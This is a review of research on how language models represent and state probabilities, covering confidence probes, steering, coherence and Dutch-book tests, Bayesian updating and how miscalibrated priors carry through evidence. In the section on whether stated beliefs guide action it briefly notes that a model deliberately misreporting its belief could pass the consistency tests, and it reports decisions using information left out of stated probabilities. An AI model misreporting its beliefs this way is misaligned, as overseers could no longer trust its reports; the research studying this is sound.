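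Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied probes to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to the model's success rate on each question, measured over 50 answers, and another to the confidence the model stated when asked how sure it was that it could solve the problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate, although the prompt used with that probe did not mention confidence.

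The directions of the two probes were almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when it writes a percentage.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The result means the probes have little in common, and Miao and Ungar's comparison with random sets of directions supports that reading. The angle also depends on the method: when they defined each direction as the difference between average activations in high and low cases, the cosine reached +0.26, a weak but real alignment.

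When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that reasoning interferes with the model's confidence. But the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem must have been enough to lower the cosine.

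Steering adds a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's activations while it writes, to test whether the direction has any effect. On mathematics questions, steering lowered Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 23% or raised it to 99%. Directions taken from base models also worked in the post-trained versions, so post-training had not erased them.

They then combined the methods, using the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steering the stated confidence towards it. This cut ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the researchers had fitted the probe to known success rates and adjusted its output using further questions with known answers. The probe's prediction was already a calibrated confidence, and steering only made the model state it. As with temperature scaling,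 the low error is not evidence about the model's original prior.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can succeed by detecting something that predicts difficulty for any model, such as the question's topic. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability and different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's. Much of what such a predictor learns is therefore probably about the question.

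Even information about the model itself may not influence its behavior. To show that a model uses its accuracy direction, researchers would have to change the activations along that direction and check whether the model became more hesitant or declined more questions. Miao and Ungar instead steered along the direction they had built from stated confidence. Their experiment shows that this direction controls the percentage the model states, but it doesn't test whether the accuracy direction affects anything.

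Still, a small model's stated confidence can reveal much less about whether its answers are right than its internal activations do. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 98% of its answers to trivia questions, 57% of which were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while a probe on its last layer reached 0.81.

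Cacioli tried to close the gap by training the model to state better percentages. The planned experiment failed because it left out every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence. An unplanned second attempt included those questions and raised the AUROC to 0.77. But the model then wrote only 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%, so both numbers were too extreme. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points.

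The gap isn't always this wide. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence already separated right answers from wrong ones very well. But they found only a modest difference in confidence between supported and contradicted claims in biographies, so this separation may not carry over from short trivia answers to longer text.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A more direct approach is to train the network to predict its own success. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to do this on trivia questions. Its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where they were mostly too low. Discrimination carried over to arithmetic much better than calibration did. The predictions ranked arithmetic questions well (an AUROC of 0.93) but had a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks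 to the training cut the Brier score to 0.042.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what such training teaches. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of that gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the researchers read the trained prediction from a probe instead of from text.

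They compared these predictions with accuracy and with the consistency of the model's answers. For a question with M options, consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option, right or wrong. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

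On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted a success rate below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

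The models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked their accuracy on new arithmetic questions but their consistency on science and medicine questions. Across all the test questions, the predictions tracked consistency more and accuracy less the further a question was from the training questions. In training, they began to track consistency before accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can estimate how concentrated its answers are on any topic, but has to learn for each topic how often it is right.

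This changes how to interpret the accuracy direction that Miao and Ungar found. They trained and tested their probe on questions from the same datasets, which is where Yax and colleagues would expect a predictor to follow accuracy. The probe may do less well on unfamiliar topics. However, Miao and Ungar left the network unchanged, while Yax and colleagues altered it so heavily that it could no longer answer questions. The study by Yax and colleagues therefore shows what a network can learn about itself, which may include information it did not contain before.

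If consistency is the only signal that carries over to new topics, calibration training won't reliably catch misconceptions there. A model may repeat a false claim learned from its training text as consistently as a true one. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting but never exceeded 0.6. On graduate-level science questions, the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for half of the questions, and half of those answers were wrong.

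## Coherence tests, which need no answer key

Researchers can measure calibration only when they know the right answers or can wait for them. Coherence tests don't need the answers, because they check a model's probabilities against one another. If two probabilities contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever the facts turn out to be. The tests therefore work even for questions nobody can answer yet, such as who will win the 2028 US presidential election.

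### Dutch books

Suppose exactly one of two outcomes, A and B, will happen, and a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. Someone with these beliefs should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if B happens. The two tickets cost $1.10 together, but they will pay only $1 whichever outcome happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money under every outcome a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from this person for $0.90 and collect $1.

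In general, let q be the probability of each event and s the number of tickets on it, with a minus sign for selling. The bettor's net gain is

$$\Pi = \sum_j s_j\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{\text{event } j \text{ happens}\} - q_j\bigr)$$

A Dutch book exists if some choice of s makes this negative under every outcome, which is possible exactly when the probabilities break the laws of probability.

If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5 when exactly one of them must be true, at least one number is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The right probabilities could be 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.5 and 0.5. Both of the model's numbers could also be far off. If the right probability for A is 0.9, the model is 30 points too low on A and 40 points too high on B. We know only that the two errors add up to at least 10 points.

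Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), found that models' judgments often break rules like this one, in some of the same systematic ways that people's do.

### Separate conversations and a single one

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They wrote 30 scenarios from ForecastBench questions, ten for each of three rules. These answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, each given in a separate conversation, break the rules:

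| Rule | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one | Nvidia's share price closes below 150 dollars on some day in 2026: 80% | It closes below 140 dollars: 90% |
| Two wordings of one event must get the same probability | Conflict between India and Pakistan directly causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

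When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. Violations were much rarer when they asked related questions one after another in the same conversation. Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios.

The size of the errors is hard to infer from the high rate for separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, because a bookmaker can turn a tiny contradiction into a large loss by raising the stakes. They also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds chance variation. If a model answers 30% half the time and 35% the other half, two wordings will disagree in half of all trials even if the wording makes no difference. Some question pairs also didn't strictly fit the rules. One pair asked whether Elon Musk would be removed as Tesla's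 chief executive and whether he would still hold the post at the end of the year. He could resign, so those probabilities can correctly add up to less than 100%.

A gap like the one between 35% and 88% is too large for such explanations, and it counts against the idea that a model has one stable prior for each event. A model that looked up a stored number would give consistent answers in every conversation. Within a single conversation, a model can make its answers consistent by reading its earlier answer and subtracting it from 100%. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists across conversations.

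Coherence within a conversation doesn't show which number is the prior, either. If Gemini had been asked first about no blockade, it might have answered 88% and then 12%, which is just as coherent as 35% and then 65%. The prior would then depend on which question came first. Anyone measuring a prior should ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations and treat the gap as part of the uncertainty.

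### How large the contradictions are

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the size of the contradictions and compared it with chance variation. They used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. In most texts, the labels are that a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They asked separately whether each label applies and whether it does not. The text is evidence, so the answers are posteriors, but the same rules hold for priors.

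One study compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev gives slightly different answers when asked the same thing twice. That variation alone would make its probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to about 0.013 more or less than 1.

| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
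| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total for a label and its opposite | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% | 32 of 480 | 200 of 480 | 57 of 480 |
| Average probability of a single label | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of the 480 pairs when its beliefs were read from token probabilities. When it stated its probabilities instead, it more often accepted both. The model and the questions were the same, so some of the incoherence must come from the method of reading the probability.

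Jev was most incoherent when it was least confident. Its totals differed from 1 by an average of 0.142 when its answer was within 20 points of 50%, and by 0.018 when its answer was at least 40 points away. Qwen's token probabilities were about equally incoherent at every level of confidence. Putting all the questions about a text into one request didn't make Jev more coherent. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested also had access to their earlier answers, which is probably what made them more coherent.

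The last row of the table shows that a coherence test sometimes reveals a calibration error. Exactly one of the three labels is right for each text, so coherent probabilities for single labels must average one third. Jev's average of 0.38 is too high, and Li, He and Li could tell without looking at the correct labels. This works because Jev leans towards "yes", which raises the probabilities of competing claims together. The test can't detect a lean towards one particular outcome, since a model that gives heads 70% and tails 30% for a fair coin is still coherent.

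Coarse answers also make the test easier to pass. About 70% of Qwen's stated probabilities were either 5% or 95%, and if a model gives 5% for a claim and 95% for its opposite, the two add up to exactly 1. Such answers can still be badly calibrated, as 5% and 95% were in Cacioli's retrained Gemma model.

### Comparing an update with the model's own numbers

Researchers can test updating in a similar way. They ask a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its posterior. A prior of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 8 imply a posterior of 67%, so a reported posterior of 90% would be inconsistent with them. The error could be in the prior, the likelihood ratio or the posterior.

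Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran this test on five families of base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. One item compares the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence about a preference for social observers. The researchers also measured how probable that sentence was after each author's name. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation

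$$\text{BCC} = \text{Corr}\left(\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)},\; \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

The term before the comma is the update that the model's own likelihoods imply, and the term after is the update the model made. Over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation, the BCC ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. It rose with model size in nearly every model family. Even that Qwen model updated in the direction its likelihoods implied only 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

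The BCC is a correlation, so it does not measure the size of the updates. A model that made every update a tenth as large as it should be would still have a BCC of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also fitted a slope, which would be 1 if updating were consistent. For the models they list, it was between 0.30 and 0.48, so these models update much less than their own likelihoods imply they should. Some of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact. The probability of a whole sentence of evidence is very low and hard to measure well, and noise in the implied updates flattens the slope. Consistent with this, the slope was lower where the evidence was less probable.

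Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, used medical records, which let them check accuracy too. They randomly split each patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, into two groups. They showed seven chat models one group and asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the other group and asked again. Each time, they measured the model's belief by the token probability of its one-letter answer. The reported posterior typically differed from the one implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods by 24 points for Llama-3.1-8B, the most consistent model, and by 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

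The extra measurements also seemed to make predictions worse, since the posterior had a worse Brier score than the prior for every model except GPT-4o. For those same six models, the calculated posterior scored better than the reported one.

The models may still have read the measurements correctly. Post-trained models often give token probabilities near 0% or 100%, as they did in the income test by Cruz and colleagues, and more evidence may push those probabilities closer to the extremes. If a model went from 70% confident and right 70% of the time to 99% confident and right 78% of the time, its Brier score would worsen from 0.210 to 0.216 even though more of its answers were right. Pal and colleagues also asked the models to state their probabilities, but the models often refused.

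### When a contradiction improves the answer

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having models take in evidence. Their measure, the information processing gap, builds on work by the statistician Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 treated updating as a rule that turns a prior and a likelihood into a posterior. In Zellner's framework, the information that a rule loses equals

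$$\Delta = \sum_h q(h)\,\log\frac{q(h)}{p^*(h)}$$

Here q(h) is the probability the model reports for hypothesis h, and p*(h) is the probability Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The gap is zero when the two match. If the model reports 90% when its own prior and likelihoods imply 67%, the gap is 0.15.

Some of the methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues found that the rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. They infer that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are wrong, so exact calculation from them gives worse answers.

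A model can update incoherently and still give a nearly correct answer. Suppose the correct prior is 20% and the evidence warrants a likelihood ratio of 3, so the correct posterior is 43%. A model that starts from the same prior but assigns a ratio of 8 would reach 67% if it applied Bayes' rule exactly. If it moves only half as far in log-odds as its own likelihoods imply, it reaches 41%.

Pal and colleagues found the opposite on diabetes records, where exact calculation usually beat the model's own update. The two results are compatible because Bayes' rule helps when a model's prior and likelihoods are better than its habits of updating, and hurts when they are worse. The size of the gap does not indicate whether it will help or hurt. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that Zellner's loss measures agreement with the prior and the likelihood, not closeness to the truth.

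### Beliefs that drift without new evidence

A coherent forecaster can't expect to become more confident tomorrow. If someone gives a claim 30% and expects the next piece of evidence to raise that to 50% or lower it to 10%, the two must be equally likely by their own estimate. If they expected a rise on average, they should already have moved. In symbols, with p₀ for the probability now and p₁ for the probability later,

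$$E[\,p_1 \mid p_0\,] = p_0$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed the property as a test of how models learn from examples in a prompt, and found violations in three experiments.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Those answers add no information about the world, so the average probability of each option should stay the same. Instead it drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the researchers first put five independently drawn answers into the prompt, or when they fine-tuned the model to match its own later probabilities.

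The table shows how good the resulting beliefs were on general exam questions, science questions and common-sense questions.

| | Exam: accuracy | Exam: ECE | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE | Common sense: accuracy | Common sense: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 61% | 0.246 | 81% | 0.125 | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 46% | 0.176 | 63% | 0.162 | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated, after five drawn answers | 61% | 0.128 | 81% | 0.126 | 78% | 0.197 |
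| Fine-tuned, after five drawn answers | 62% | 0.157 | 81% | 0.085 | 77% | 0.067 |

Without intervention, the model settled on much worse beliefs than it started with. Starting from five drawn answers restored accuracy, but calibration improved on one set of questions, stayed the same on another and became clearly worse on the third. Fine-tuning lowered the ECE on all three sets when the model started from five drawn answers, but not when it started from one. Kim and colleagues state that removing drift does not ensure calibration.

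*Martingale Score* uses the same rule to look for entrenchment, the tendency of reasoning to strengthen whatever a model already thought. The researchers had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debate forum and the fate of submitted research papers. A second model rated the belief expressed at the start and end of each piece of reasoning. They then fitted a line:

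$$p_1 - p_0 = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,p_0$$

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. With a slope of 0.1 and β₀ of −0.05, a belief of 80% would rise by 3 percentage points on average, and a belief of 20% would fall by 3. Positive scores were widespread across models and subjects, and where the outcomes were known, higher scores were associated with worse Brier scores.

A non-zero score can come from a miscalibrated prior even when the updating is correct, because the martingale rule holds only for what a model itself expects. Suppose a model gives 90% to claims of which only 60% are true, then updates exactly by Bayes' rule on the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. The model expects its probability to stay at 90% on average, but because fewer of the claims are true than it thinks, the average falls to 85%. Evidence tends to move an overconfident prior back towards the middle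 in this way, which gives a negative score. The positive scores mean that probabilities tended to move away from the middle. Either the starting beliefs were too close to even, or the reasoning made them too extreme. The link between positive scores and worse accuracy makes the second explanation more likely.

### Whether stated beliefs guide action

People normally act on their beliefs. Pal and colleagues asked the seven models for probabilities on open questions from Metaculus. They then told each model the going probability, gave it money to bet and instructed it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 70% when the going probability is 60% should bet that it will happen.

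No model bet on the side its belief favoured more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models mostly bet against their own beliefs. In a version that rewarded caution about large losses, most models' bets were further from the best bet than no bet at all. Most models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. Their choices were stable, with a correlation of 85% to 90% between two versions of the test with different goals. The models seem to have based their bets on something consistent other than the probabilities they had given.

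Seeing the market probability can explain why a model makes a smaller bet, but not normally why it bets on the other side. The market probability is itself evidence, so a sensible model would revise its belief towards it, but a belief of 70% that moves towards 60% is still above 60%.

Pal and colleagues also report that models with better-calibrated token probabilities bet less consistently. The rank correlations were −0.46 and −0.25, and with only seven models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

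*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests the link with fewer assumptions, because it assumes nothing about how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or one of several causes of fever or crying in children. The researchers asked for the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another they asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

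If a model's stated probability contains everything it knows about a patient, its decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% probability of having a condition, but diagnoses one group and rules out the condition in the other. If more patients in the diagnosed group turn out to be ill, the model used information in its decision that it left out of its probability. Decisions contained some extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the probabilities did not remove it. The amount was mostly modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability cut the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

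Decisions should also shift towards treating the patient as ill when the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly shifted in the opposite direction only for Llama 4 Scout on fever. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model which passes both tests behaves exactly like some nearly rational decision-maker who truly holds the stated belief. A model that deliberately misreports its belief could still pass both.

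The researchers then compared these results with a test of coherence. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill, first with one fact about the patient hidden and then with each value that fact could take. The first answer should equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how probable the model considered each value. The two usually differed by much more for the language models than for a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The language models whose decisions best matched their beliefs were not necessarily the most coherent.

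### Why a bad prior can pass

Coherence tests of updating can't detect a prior that is wrong by a constant amount. Let λ be the right log-odds for a claim before some evidence, and let the model's prior be too high by c. If the model weighs the evidence correctly and its log likelihood ratio is r, the model's change in belief is

$$(\lambda + c + r) - (\lambda + c) = r$$

The error c cancels out. Suppose the right prior is 20% and the model's is 69%, which is nine times too high in odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 should raise the probability to 67%, but it raises the model's to 95%. Both shifts are the same size in log-odds, so a test like the BCC would give the model a perfect score. A Dutch book test wouldn't detect the error either, as long as the model gives the opposite claim 31% before the evidence and 5% after it.

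Coherence tests are even easier to pass when the evidence is very strong. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a human experiment with GPT-4o and a Claude model, and found that both reported posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models considered the evidence impossible under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero, so the agreement can't be used to judge the prior.

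Repairing a contradiction improves the probabilities, but often by very little. In the Dutch book example, subtracting 0.05 from both 0.6 and 0.5 makes them add up to 1 and lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005, whichever outcome happens. If the right probability for A is 0.9, the expected sum falls from 0.430 to 0.425, while the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would lower it to 0.180. Coherence therefore removes only 2% of the avoidable error. The other 98% remains in the repaired prior, which a bookmaker could exploit only by knowing something about A.

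## How an error in the starting belief carries through Bayes' rule

A wrong prior can pass a coherence test because its error cancels out of the comparison. The error does not cancel out of the belief itself. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is an addition:

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} + \log\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If the first term on the right is too high by c, the left side is also too high by c, whatever the evidence.

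Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that Llama-3.1-8B combines prior and evidence much as Bayes' rule does. They treated up to 128 examples of a persona's yes-or-no answers in the prompt as evidence, and steering the model's activations towards or away from the persona as a change in the prior. The two effects added up in log-odds, and a formula built on that sum predicted the model's answers at new steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. However, each extra example counted for less than the one before, so the model did not weigh the evidence as an ideal observer would.

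### One piece of evidence

Suppose the available information justifies a prior of 80% for a claim, or odds of 4 to 1, but a model assigns it 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. The model then receives evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is false. The justified odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or 29%, so the claim is now probably false. The model's odds fall only to 9.9 to 1, or 91%. Its odds are about 25 times too high both before and after the update, so bringing it down to 29% would take additional evidence that is about 25 times more likely if the claim is false.

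A model with an underconfident prior of 55% would update to about 11%, which is overconfident because it is further from 50% than 29% is.

Now suppose the evidence comes from a test that is right ten times in eleven, so either result has a likelihood ratio of 10. The Brier scores below are averages over many claims, 80% of which are true.

| | Justified prior | Overconfident prior | Underconfident prior |
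|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 80% | 99% | 55% |
| After a result against the claim | 29% | 91% | 11% |
| After a result for the claim | 98% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Brier score before the test | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.223 |
| Brier score after the test | 0.070 | 0.169 | 0.080 |

The overconfident prior scores better than the underconfident one before the test, but about twice as badly after it. A benchmark that scores only priors could therefore rank two models in the wrong order for someone who plans to show them evidence.

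### Priors of 0 and 1

Evidence can't change a prior of 0, because its odds are zero, and zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still zero. It can't change a prior of 1 either, because that prior gives the opposite claim a probability of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conditioning as setting every possibility that contradicts the evidence to zero and scaling up the rest in proportion. Scaling can greatly increase a small probability, but it leaves a probability of zero unchanged. Statisticians therefore advise reserving 0 for contradictions and 1 for logical truths.

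The number an analyst substitutes for a written "100%" can also determine whether a model seems to have updated too much or too little. The contrary evidence above should lower a prior of 99% to 91%, but a prior of 99.9% only to 99%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses a floor of one in a million when comparing models' beliefs with the correct ones, and a prior that close to certainty would barely move.

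### Priors for a quantity

For a quantity, the harm depends on the prior's strength as well as its centre. Take a fair coin that lands heads 50 times in 100 flips. Beta(7,3) and Beta(70,30) both start with a mean of 0.70, but their posterior means are 0.52 and 0.60. With a prior of strength m and n flips, the share of the prior's error that remains in the estimate is

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

After 100 flips, the remaining error is 9% of the starting error for Beta(7,3) and half of it for Beta(70,30). The middle 95% of the first posterior runs from 0.43 to 0.61, which includes the true value of 0.5, while that of the second runs from 0.53 to 0.67 and excludes it. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes 90 flips in total with the weaker prior and 900 with the stronger one.

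An underconfident prior makes an estimate shift too much in response to noise. If a Beta(500,500) prior is justified for ordinary coins, seven heads in ten flips should move the estimated chance of heads from 50% to only 50.2%. Starting from Beta(1,1), the same flips would move it to 67%.

### When data wash out a prior

With enough independent evidence, even the 99% prior stops mattering in practice. After a second result against the claim, the justified probability is 4% and the model's is 50%. After the fourth, both are at or below 1%. The odds still differ by a factor of 25, but few decisions would depend on that difference.

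Blackwell and Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it with coins. Two agents start from different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. If neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will converge.

Convergence can be slow. In QuantEcon's simulation, one agent starts from Beta(1,8), the other from Beta(8,1), and the coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their probabilities of heads on the next flip differ by only about 1 percentage point. But they assign probabilities of about 38% and 62% to the coin's chance of heads being above 64%. This gap, the largest for any such threshold, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of flips, so reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 flips.

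Two agents can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose both rule out any chance of heads above 50%. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, their estimates will both settle at 50%, and they will become more overconfident in that estimate as they see more flips.

Data also can't correct a prior if they fit the competing explanations equally well, because conditioning on them doesn't change the ratio of the explanations' probabilities. If a model assigns one infection nine times the probability of another, and a blood test gives the same result for both, the ratio stays at nine however often the doctor repeats the test.

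The prior can even determine whether evidence raises or lowers a probability. In the Encyclopedia's example, observing a hundred black ravens raises the probability that the next one is black under some coherent priors and lowers it under others. The probability would fall for someone who believed, say, that the area held only about a hundred black ravens and several white ones.

### Evidence that repeats itself

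An error in the starting belief also takes longer to wash out when pieces of evidence share their errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated this effect for reports that are each right 65% of the time. One such report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so six independent reports would be enough to undo the 25-fold error above. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and only one if they are copies.

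At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of agreeing reports from one source would be worth less than 1.8 independent ones in this setup, which is too few to undo the error.

Shao and colleagues also gave models such reports and stated how reliable and correlated they were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed them almost perfectly. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of one report as about 2.9 separate reports. Web pages and messages from other agents rarely come with a stated correlation, so even the stronger models may do worse in ordinary use.

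*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a set of documents or a tool may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three messages. It also found that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches an answer they already find plausible. Evidence from a similar model is therefore likely to reinforce a bad prior.

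### Deciding what to check

Data can wash out a prior only if someone collects them. An agent that chooses its own checks can rank them by expected information gain, the amount by which it expects a result to reduce its uncertainty:

$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{prior}) - E\bigl[H(\text{posterior})\bigr]$$

Here H is entropy in bits. The agent has to calculate the expectation from its current beliefs, so an error in those beliefs also affects what it decides to check.

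For the test that is right ten times in eleven, the expected gain is 0.38 bits at the justified prior of 80%, 0.03 bits at an overconfident 99%, and 0.56 bits at an underconfident 55%. Suppose the agent runs a test only when it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits. With the justified prior, it runs one test and stops if the result supports the claim, because another would add only 0.06 bits. With the overconfident prior, it never tests, so it never gets the evidence that could correct that prior. With the underconfident prior, it runs a second test after a supporting result, because it is still only 92% sure and expects to gain another 0.18 bits.

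*From Prompts to Posteriors* measured how much worse models do when they choose experiments based on wrong beliefs. Models had to identify one of eight invented protein classes, starting from a correct prior that the researchers supplied. Without reasoning, their final probability for the right class was over 30 points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. This gap reflects both poor choices of experiment and misreadings of the results. Because the starting prior was correct, the errors arose during updating, and each wrong posterior became the prior for the next choice. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent.

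Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, give an exact stopping rule for a simple game. One of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the prize's value by γ. The best policy is to choose a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ, and until then to look inside the most probable one. Suppose there are two boxes, the prize is worth 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that should be 80% confident in one box should look first, which guarantees 0.9. If it is 99% confident instead, it chooses that box immediately and wins 0.8 on average. An agent that should be 95% confident but is only 80% confident looks unnecessarily and gets 0.9 instead of an average of 0.95.

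When the prompt gave the boxes' probabilities, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games with reasoning and 20% without reasoning. With reasoning but no probabilities, it followed the best policy in 23% of games. This isn't evidence of a bad prior, because the model had no way to work out the probabilities.

A second test let the same model answer obscure factual questions directly or search first and take a penalty. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.618. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to correct the stated confidence, which cut the ECE to 0.029, and put the corrected confidence in the prompt. The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

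The gain was probably small because the model hadn't been acting on its stated confidence. It got 23% of the questions right without searching, so given that ECE, its average stated confidence was probably above 80%. With this test's penalty for searching, an agent should answer directly whenever its confidence is above about 38%. If the model had acted on its stated confidence, it would hardly ever have searched, but it searched on 61% of questions. Never searching scored 0.226, which is a better indication of how much the overconfident prior could have lowered the score.

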